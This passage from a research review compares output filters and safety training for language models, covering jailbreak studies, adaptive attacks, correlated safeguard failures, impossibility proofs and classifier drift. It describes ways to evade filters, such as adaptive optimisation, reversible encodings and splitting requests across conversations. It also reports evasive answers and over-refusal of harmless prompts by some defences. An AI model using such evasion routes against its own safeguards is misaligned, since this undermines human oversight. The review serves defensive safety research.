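On toxic prompts, the four results correspond to an $r$ of about 7.8%, 2.1%, 1.5% and 0.3%. The true averages would be somewhat higher because some prompts are much riskier than others.

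Data removal and the output filter used different classifiers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The classifier that had selected the training text was also used to score the outputs, which should have favoured data removal, but the output filter still did better. Human ratings broadly agreed with the automatic scores across the methods.

Removing data may not be the strongest form of training to compare with a filter. In the 2020 study, Xu and colleagues tested two forms of training on smaller chatbots with 400 million parameters. A classifier flagged 6.8% of replies when they removed flagged examples from the training data, and as few as 0.2% when they instead replaced the target replies in those examples with a change of subject.

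One advantage of data removal over reinforcement learning is that training never scores the generator's own text, so it does not reward the generator for finding what the classifier misses. This may help explain why the filter remained so effective on the generator trained with the strictest removal. On toxic prompts, the filter cut $r$ by a factor of about six for that generator, compared with about five for the original generator.

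### The cost to minority groups and dialects

Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to text that mentions minority groups, even when it is harmless, and to text in African-American English. A developer who removes everything such a classifier flags also removes much harmless writing by and about these groups.

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect by testing how well their models predicted different kinds of text. The strictest data removal made the model predict web text about as poorly as an untreated model less than a third of its size. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but data removal harmed its predictions more for sentences about female actors. It also harmed predictions more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the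 English associated with white Americans.

The output filter appeared fairer, with a similar small loss for every group. But this measure can hide severe bias in a filter, as the researchers proved. Suppose that a filter accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$. It can then make a text less likely by at most a factor of $\epsilon$, so the prediction loss per token for a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

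$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}.$$

A filter that rejects 99% of texts about female actors would raise the loss on a 100-token text about them by no more than 0.046 per token, although users would hardly ever see such a text. The experiment therefore shows that data removal reduced coverage of these groups, but it doesn't establish whether the filter did too.

The same biases distort the grading. Of the most strictly trained model's continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". When strong measures against toxicity were combined, human judges found most of the continuations with very high scores harmless. Lowering the automatic score further might remove more text about gay people without making the model any less toxic.

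### Best-of-sixteen against reinforcement learning

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) compared two ways of using a preference model's scores, to select answers and to train a generator. They trained the preference model to predict which of two answers people would find less harmful, while also taking account of helpfulness. One system drew 16 answers and kept the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. They called this rejection sampling, although it was a form of best-of-$n$ with no threshold. The other system was trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the same preference model scored highly.

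The team built both systems with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to a system without knowing which one it was, tried to make it behave badly, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, best-of-16 was the hardest to attack.

The preference model, however, gave the generators trained by reinforcement learning better scores as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters their scores matched those of best-of-16. Both systems were built to do well on these scores, so the crowdworkers' ratings are better evidence. Those ratings are noisy, though. When other people reviewed a sample of the attacks, they often disagreed about which had succeeded.

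Ganguli and colleagues also noted that best-of-16 tended to be harmless by being evasive. The least harmful of 16 answers to a hostile question may well be the one that says the least. The attack ratings didn't measure usefulness, so some of best-of-16's advantage could have come from avoiding the question.

### Comparisons on newer models

Recent comparisons mostly set a new training method against a filter that somebody else built. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state what the user really wants before answering. They used 100 disguised harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, with explanations and answers written by a larger model. They then ran an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers:

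| System | Harmful requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original model | 88% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 98% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API or Llama Guard 3 as a filter | over 50% with either |
| Training to state the user's intent | 19% |

The filters did better than one kind of training and worse than another. OpenAI's filter also considerably increased refusals of harmless requests, while training on intent reduced them. But neither classifier provided the training signal. The trained model had learned from 100 disguised requests prepared for the purpose, while the filters were unmodified general products. A filter trained on the same requests would have made the comparison fairer.

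In the 2025 *WaltzRL* experiments, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B gave somewhat fewer unsafe answers with Llama Guard 4 as a filter than after training alone. With the filter, it also refused more than three times as many harmless prompts, so a developer could reasonably prefer either approach. The filter and the training again used different signals.

A weak classifier can make filtering look almost useless. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six open models using undisguised unsafe questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With Llama Guard, the share of questions answered fell by at most four percentage points, and on two models it rose by about two points. Blocking answers can't cause a rise, so differences of that size are probably noise.

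Another defence in the same study, which has the model examine the request before answering, cut the share to between 0% and 8.5%. It also led one model to refuse more than half of a set of safe but suspicious-sounding prompts. Most of the unsafe questions were evidently recognisable, and Llama Guard added little because it failed to catch them. Anthropic's classifiers cut successful attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice between filtering and training.

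Neither result compares a filter with training alone, because the generators behind the filters also had safety training. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two contributions by counting how often a system gave the filter's fixed refusal message. In one set of tests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 attacks and the generator refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced 41–45% of the refusals. The filter may have added less protection than that, because the generator might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway.

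### An experiment that would settle it

When both systems used the same scores and people judged the answers, using the scores at run time was safer than training on them. This was true in 2020 with imitation learning and in 2022 with reinforcement learning. The DeepMind study also supports this, though with different classifiers. Filtering a trained generator did better than either method alone in both the DeepMind study and the *WaltzRL* experiments.

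This is reasonable evidence that a generator trained with a classifier tends not to learn everything the classifier can detect, but the direct comparisons are old. They don't cover deliberative alignment or safe-completion training, from which a generator may learn more than a classifier's verdicts. Ball and Haupt trained newer generators on a filter's scores, but they always tested with the filter in place, so their results don't show how well training can replace it.

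A decisive experiment would start with a current model that has had no safety training, so that previously learned refusals don't affect the result. Researchers would test the model alone, with an output filter, after reinforcement learning against the filter's classifier, and with both the training and the filter. They would adjust the filter's threshold and the strength of the training penalty until the filtered and trained systems refused equal shares of harmless requests, because otherwise either design could look safer just by refusing more. People who didn't know which system wrote each answer would judge its harm and usefulness. The researchers would repeat the training several times, since reinforcement learning can give different results each time.

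The number of answers the judges need depends on how often the prompts produce bad ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.2% and 0.4% bad answers, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 12,000 answers from each system. If harder prompts raised those rates to 10% and 20%, about 200 from each would be enough, which is why the Facebook team could learn something from 180 conversations.

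Running the filter on the trained generator's answers would also show whether training had taught the generator to evade the classifier. Suppose the filter catches 90% of the original generator's bad answers. If it still catches about 90% of those that remain after training, the generator has simply become safer. If it catches only 10%, the classifier can't detect most of the remaining bad answers, and the developer has lost much of the benefit of keeping the filter.

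## Which safeguard withstands deliberate evasion

Attackers have beaten both trained generators and output filters, and published tests seldom give attackers the same time and information against each. Using both usually makes an attack harder, because a single prompt then has to get past both. The added difficulty is smaller if attacks that beat one also tend to beat the other, or if the attacker has prepared for both.

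### The attacker's two conditions

An attacker facing a trained generator with no filter needs a prompt that gets the generator to write the forbidden answer. An attacker facing a filter needs an answer that is useful but scores below the filter's threshold. These requirements can conflict even if the generator has no safety training, because the clearest answer is usually the easiest for the filter to recognise. If the developer uses both safeguards, the same prompt has to overcome the generator's training and produce an answer that passes the filter.

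Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions whose answers are easy to check. They made models refuse ordinary maths or biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. If $a_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $a_J$ is the accuracy of the answers it gives when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

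$$\frac{a_0 - a_J}{a_0}.$$

Both attacks got past the model's refusals, but one reduced its accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while the other barely reduced it. A test that counts every answer as a successful attack therefore overstates what some attackers gain.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Across the models, the loss was larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mostly needed recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so jailbreaks may still considerably reduce a model's performance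 on work with many steps.

The strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested, an automated one, got 92–100% of disguised requests about harmful biology past Anthropic's filter on three models and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The versions of the attack with the lowest classifier scores reduced accuracy no more than the others. The evasion test used only 25 requests, and the accuracy figures come from separate, harmless questions. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe to release.

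### When two safeguards fail together

Let $p$ be the share of attacks that would beat the generator's training alone, and $q$ the share that would beat the filter alone. If these failures are independent, a share $pq$ of attacks beats both, so two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would fail together 1% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends this to ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, no less often than one safeguard alone.

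Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation $\phi$ between two yes/no outcomes is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always match. The joint failure rate is

$$pq + \phi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

With $p = q = 0.1$, this gives:

| Correlation $\phi$ | Attacks that beat both safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The safeguards' failures can be highly correlated even if the safeguards work differently. Suppose that 10% of attacks are strong and beat each safeguard 82% of the time, that the rest are weak and beat each one 2% of the time, and that failures are independent within each group. Each safeguard then fails on 10% of all attacks. If failures were also independent overall, 1% of attacks would beat both safeguards, but 6.8% do. An attacker who learns which attacks are strong will use only those and beat both safeguards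 67% of the time.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this correlation for all 21 pairs of seven safeguards. For comparison, the researchers ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards. The harmful behaviours it produced in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. Among pairs that didn't include a guard model, controlling for how easy each behaviour was to elicit removed 71% of the association. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment can't show whether pairing different kinds of safeguard helps.

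Developers therefore need to test the assembled system. In the same study, estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated how many attacks got through, wherever the data could show a difference. They also understated false alarms, predicting that the combined system would refuse 60% of the harmless requests in the test when it refused 83%.

Shared blind spots are another source of correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially models that are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. Both findings concern errors on ordinary questions, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. But Anthropic fine-tunes a Claude model to guard other Claude models,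 and a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the guarded model may also hide it from the guard.

When a generator and its checker make the same error, the system raises no alarm, just as when both are right. Using probes to read activations may not solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that the errors of probes on different models were at least as correlated as errors in the models' outputs. Cunningham and colleagues had more encouraging results when they paired a probe with a classifier that reads text.

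### The classifier inside a trained generator

A generator trained to refuse certain requests has to distinguish them from the rest, so it may contain something like a filter of its own. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in a range of chat models depended on one direction in each model's activations.

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a model they needed to predict its refusals. They trained a linear classifier on activations from the first layers of four open models to predict whether the full model would refuse or comply, including when the full model made the wrong choice. They scored the classifier with F1, which reaches 100% only if it finds every refusal and raises no false alarms.

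The best of these approximations scored above 80% with only the first fifth of the model's layers. Some of that success came from learning the style of the test prompts. When Noirot Ferrand and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of prompts and tested it on another, it needed more layers. For Gemma, it needed about half of them to reach 90%, instead of a fifth. Approximations also needed about half of the layers to match the models reliably on adversarial prompts. At that size, they usually repeated more than 70% of the full model's mistakes on these prompts, and more than 95% for Llama 2.

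These results show that the two designs overlap. A generator trained to refuse works partly like a generator behind an input filter, so persuading it partly means evading a classifier. But the built-in classifier judges the request before the generator writes anything, whereas an output filter can judge the answer. The developer also can't replace the built-in classifier or adjust its threshold without changing the generator.

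An activation probe used as a filter reads the same activations that determine whether the generator refuses. A disguise that changes those activations enough to prevent a refusal might also lower the probe's score. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe's errors with those of another filter, so their comparison does not show how much the probe's errors overlap with failures of the generator's own refusals.

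A classifier's ability to predict refusals doesn't prove that the generator decides the same way. The models in the main experiments had about 7 or 8 billion parameters and either refused or complied. A generator with safe-completion training chooses among several kinds of answer, so a single yes/no classifier may describe it less well.

### Limits on filters that can't see inside the generator

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some generators, no prompt filter can work if it runs much faster than the generator and can't read its internals. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them. They construct a generator that has time to solve such a puzzle, and a harmful prompt that a filter without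 enough time to solve it can't distinguish from a harmless one.

The theorem shows that a prompt filter that uses little compute can't be guaranteed to work for every possible generator. It doesn't show that any deployed generator behaves like the one in the proof. Ball and colleagues admit that the generator in the proof may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs running on Ethereum. The theorem also doesn't cover activation probes, which read the generator's internals.

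Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter uses more computation than the generator. For this proof, they assume that neither the filter nor the generator can check directly whether an answer is harmful. That assumption might fit a business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out, but it fits poorly for an insult or an injury in a story, which a reader can recognise on the page. Ball and colleagues grant that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

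The paper's proofs show that external filters can fail, but they don't show that training succeeds. They therefore only partly support its conclusion that safety has to come from inside the model.

### Limits on judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably enforce rules about what a text means. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. A filter therefore can't identify every harmful program that a generator might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. In practice, malware scanners catch many harmful programs and miss others.

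Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. If a generator can rewrite its answer in any reversible code, and the user may know how to reverse it, a filter that reads only the answer can't tell a harmless text from an encoded forbidden one. To be certain, it would have to block everything. This assumes the generator follows the encoding instructions perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result doesn't strictly apply to a filter that considers the prompt as well as the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

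A user may be able to assemble something forbidden from parts that are each harmless. If the user requests the parts in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives them together. This evasion works only if the user already knows which parts to request and how to combine them, which may be the difficult step.

A trained generator has the same weakness, since it also handles each conversation separately. The argument is therefore no reason to prefer training to filtering, but it does support measures that cover many requests, such as monitoring accounts or limiting who can use a model.

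### Limits on making bad answers rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make an argument against relying on training. They treat a generator as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with distributions $P_+$ and $P_-$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Training can make $\alpha$ very small, but $\alpha$ is only the weight of the bad part before the generator reads a prompt. Each sentence in the prompt acts as evidence about which part is speaking. If every sentence is $r$ times as probable under the bad part as under the good one, then after $k$ sentences the odds in favour of the bad part are

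$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, r^k.$$

Suppose that the bad part starts with a weight $\alpha$ of one in a million, and that each sentence the attacker adds multiplies its odds by $r = 10$. Six sentences bring the odds to about even. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three more sentences. In this model, making bad behaviour rarer helps much less against an attacker than against ordinary users.

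The conclusion depends heavily on the mixture assumption. If a generator gave a bad answer one time in a million regardless of the prompt, no prompt could raise that probability. Real generators do respond to prompts, and Wolf and colleagues found some support for their model in experiments on LLaMA, but they did not show that every trained generator divides into two such parts. The theorem also allows prompts of any length, whereas a developer can limit their length.

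Wolf and colleagues extend the result to best-of-$n$ sampling. If the prompt has made nearly every answer bad, the best of them is probably bad too. A filter with a threshold can still block all of them, so under this model the attacker also needs answers that the classifier misses.

### Attacking the whole system

Many jailbreak studies test generators without a filter, although deployed systems often have one. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes an input filter, the answer passes an output filter, and a judge finds the answer harmful. They tested ten published attacks on seven generators with six filters, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics.

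The table gives their results for three of the filters. The last column covers nine attacks on the open model Mistral-7B and gives the range of attempts in which both the prompt and the answer passed:

| Filter | Undisguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Attack attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0–64% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0–26% |
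| OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 0–5% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tested could be detected by at least one filter. A developer needs a higher standard than that, because they have to choose a filter in advance and accept its false alarms. PromptGuard, one of the filters the paper credits with stopping most attacks, also flagged every harmless request.

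The filters' pass rates are weak evidence that attacks which succeed against better-trained generators are also harder for filters to detect. That correlation would be harmful because the same attacks would tend to get past both safeguards, but the pass rates include attempts that the generator refused. One attack succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B and 6% against Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Guard flagged 81% of Mistral's answers to that attack and only 16% of Llama's. Many of the unflagged Llama answers were probably refusals, which a filter should pass.

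The attacks in the main experiment took no account of the filters. In a smaller test on Mistral-7B, Xin and colleagues changed one automated attack so that it kept trying until an answer both satisfied the judge and passed OpenAI's Moderation API:

| Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
| Filter, attack unchanged | 28.4% |
| Filter, attack adapted to it | 88.3% |

The filter stopped most attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but few that were. The adapted attack needed 3.4 rounds on average instead of 2.0, so the filter did increase the effort required. This was close to a test of a filter alone, because the generator resisted very little. The filter was OpenAI's, the weakest of the three in the earlier table.

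Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that attacks designed for layered filters have also succeeded.

### Equal effort against each design

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test of a safeguard means little unless the attackers know how it works and have plenty of time and computation to adapt to it. They attacked 12 published defences under these conditions and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against three defences that relied on training. The same kind of attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against a fourth.

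Filters didn't necessarily do better than trained generators. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and warn against comparing the results. Most of the filters were small classifiers, and the automated attacker received their scores, which a company would normally hide. Many of the defences were meant to stop instructions hidden in documents that a model reads, which is a different problem from blocking harmful content that a user asks for.

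Anthropic's test of each layer of its first Constitutional Classifiers is closer to a fair comparison. The filters stopped far more attacks than safety training did, but participants had written the attack prompts to beat the full system. The test therefore doesn't show how well either safeguard would have held up against people attacking it alone.

A fairer experiment could use the four systems from the comparison proposed in the previous section, with the protected ones adjusted to refuse equal shares of harmless requests. The researchers would assign attackers to the systems at random and give them all the same hours, number of queries, prize money and description of the safeguards. Each system would face both human and automated attacks, because automated attacks alone could make a system look safer than it is. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, human attackers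 together succeeded in every case, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

Graders would compare each answer with what the unprotected generator could provide, so that a useless answer wouldn't count as a success. The main results would be how long each team took to get its first useful answer, as Ziegler and colleagues measured for the injury filter, and how long it took to find a universal jailbreak.

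The researchers could also replay every attack against the safety training alone and the filter alone to measure how often both fail. They would need to run each attack more than once, because results can vary between runs. If attackers needed much longer to beat the combined system than either safeguard alone, the developer would have good reason to use both. If the combined system took about as long to beat as the filter alone, the safety training would add little protection against deliberate attack.

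## What happens when the inputs or the model change

Developers test a safeguard on one generator and one mix of requests, and both soon change. Users send new kinds of prompts, and more of them may start requesting harmful content. The developer may fine-tune or replace the generator, or change the policy on what to block. These changes affect filters and trained generators differently, and the two take different amounts of work to repair.

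### When more of the requests are harmful

Users can see far more bad text even if the classifier stays exactly the same. Take a filter with figures close to those of Redwood Research's injury filter. It rejects half of all harmless outputs ($f = 0.5$) and misses 0.0585% of bad ones ($m = 0.000585$). If 2.5% of the generator's raw outputs are bad, the bad share of what users see is

$$\frac{0.025 \times 0.000585}{0.025 \times 0.000585 + 0.975 \times 0.5} \approx 0.003\%.$$

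If users' prompts become so hostile that half of the raw outputs are bad, it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.000585}{0.5 \times 0.000585 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.12\%.$$

Writing the formula as odds shows where the increase comes from. The odds that a visible output is bad are

$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{m}{1-f}.$$

The filter determines only the second factor, which hasn't changed. The first factor rises from 1/39 to 1, so the odds are 39 times as high.

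A trained generator without a filter has the same problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that it gives a bad answer to 0.01% of ordinary requests and 3% of harmful ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, about 0.04% of its answers are bad, and if half are harmful, about 1.5% are. A safety figure for either design is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of requests it was measured on.

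A rising share of harmful requests can also make a filter catch a smaller fraction of them if the developer sets the threshold to flag a fixed share of traffic, because the number of flags stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this kind of threshold as a way to adjust activation probes after a model update without labelling new prompts. On one dataset, the probes had caught 37–42% of harmful prompts before the update. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5% during the update, the adjusted probes caught only 21–23%, and when it rose to 25%, they caught 4–5%.

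### Thresholds set on different traffic

Developers can avoid that problem by setting the threshold on harmless prompts alone. To get a false-alarm rate of 5%, they score a collection of harmless prompts and choose the threshold that 5% of the scores exceed. But the rate holds only for prompts like those in the collection.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how far a detector's false-alarm rate can drift when the prompts change. One of the jailbreak detectors they tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran it on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The false-alarm rate rose to 11.6% with Llama-3 as the underlying model, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.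 Setting the threshold on only 200 prompts would typically put the rate off by about 1.5 percentage points, so most of the increase must come from the change in prompts.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also revealed kinds of attack that the detectors mostly missed. Some of these detectors had done well on the usual summary measure, which ignores the threshold and measures the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt.

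A change in format or style can have a similar effect. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a filter that compares texts for similarity. It reports that a threshold with no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's after the request templates and source formats changed. With the first model, the stricter standard of evidence also cut the number of real problems detected from 11 out of 19 to 1. Because the templates and formats changed together, the test can't show which mattered more.

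Some classifiers leave developers little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a classifier that reasons before its verdict and gives nearly every text a score of zero or one. When the researchers limited it to 1% false alarms, it caught only about a tenth as much harmful text as before.

A trained generator has no threshold that could be set wrongly, but it can still refuse harmless requests from real users more often than it did in testing. The developer can't fix that by changing one number.

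### Long prompts and conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) tested activation probes on several changes in input at once. The researchers built the probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested the probes on very long prompts made by combining a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

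The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, which works badly when the harmful part is short. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh a short harmful request.

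The design that the researchers selected for further tests looks at ten tokens at a time. With a single set of attention weights, its score is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the harm score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. The probe averages within each window and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage.

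| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Sliding-window probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
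| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts solved the length problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The sliding window did nearly as well without any training on long prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that missed 4.8% of long attacks.

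When a probe relies on its highest score across a prompt, a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The better designs helped much less with the other changes. The sliding-window probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training included such conversations. It also missed 42% of the jailbreaks that a language model wrote for the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both, but running it on every prompt costs more than 10,000 times as much as running a probe. When Kramár and colleagues used Flash only for prompts on which the probe was uncertain, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, however, and the score counted false alarms on ordinary traffic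 much more heavily than misses.

These findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini. They don't show whether a trained generator handles long prompts better, because the researchers tested only classifiers, not Gemini's own refusals.

### Unfamiliar kinds of harm

A filter can sometimes recognise a kind of harm that was missing from its training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed topics from a small classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on those topics. On three of the four, it did about as well as a version trained on the full data. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, perhaps because a request to copy a text doesn't look dangerous.

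Naming an unfamiliar harm is harder. *ProGuard* (2025) tested guard models after removing half of the categories from the list they work from, and most struggled to recognize that some unsafe content no longer fitted the list. A filter doesn't need this skill if it only blocks content, but it does if a developer wants to learn about new dangers from its reports.

Results on public test sets can overstate how well a filter generalises. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model scored 91.0% on public prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones. Its training data may have included public prompts. A Granite Guardian model scored lower on the public prompts but dropped only 6.5 percentage points on the new ones. A developer choosing between the two by their public scores would probably have picked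 the wrong one.

AI agents pose a newer difficulty because each step of a harmful task can look harmless. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on harmful tasks divided into steps. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. When shown every step, the best guard, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27%.

Trained generators also do worse on harms that their training barely covered. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started with three open models that other people had modified to stop refusing requests. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 73–94% of the requests in three safety tests. After ordinary DPO, they still gave harmful answers to 16.5% of requests in well-covered categories and 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data.

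Kumar and colleagues then changed the order of training without adding any examples. For each prompt, they compared the untrained model's answer with the safe and unsafe answers in the training data, and counted the example as easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe one. Training went from easy examples to hard ones in three stages, each using the previous stage's model as the reference for DPO. Harmful answers fell to 4.4% in the well-covered categories and 7.5% in the others. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, yet harmful answers about them fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

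So a generator can learn something broader than its examples, and how much it learns depends on the training method. None of these tests left the same category out of training for both a filter and a generator, so we can't tell from the percentages which design generalises better.

### Other languages

*UbuntuGuard* provides an unusually broad test of filters outside the major languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, began with questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other specialists in six African countries had written to expose unsafe answers. Language models turned these into written policies and conversations that obeyed or broke them. The researchers translated the results by machine into ten African languages, discarding poor translations. The scores combine misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect:

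| Classifier | All in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| *Qwen3Guard* | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard, a multilingual guard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
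| Llama-3.3, a general model with 70 billion parameters | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

Nearly every filter did worse outside English. PolyGuard was consistent across languages but not very accurate in any of them. Some of the decline may come from the translations, since native speakers checked only a sample in four languages.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports that a threshold a developer has checked only in English gives less reliable decisions in languages with less training data, and that nothing alerts users to the difference.

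For trained generators, the effect of language is less consistent. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages. It was easier to get harmful answers from 22 of them in English than in languages with little training data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgments, found that models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and that they were weakest against jailbreaks. A developer therefore can't tell whether a generator is safe in Hausa just from knowing that it was trained mostly in English.

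### When the policy changes

The *UbuntuGuard* results are also relevant to policy changes, because each conversation came with its own rules. Llama Guard 3 classifies text using categories fixed during its training, which may explain why it scored only 50 even in English. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change what the models block by editing the policy.

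That flexibility has limits. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did much worse than the smaller one when the policy itself was in an African language. A filter that reads a long policy for every exchange also costs more to run than a probe. But a developer who only wants to be stricter or more lenient about the same kind of harm can change the threshold on any filter with graded scores.

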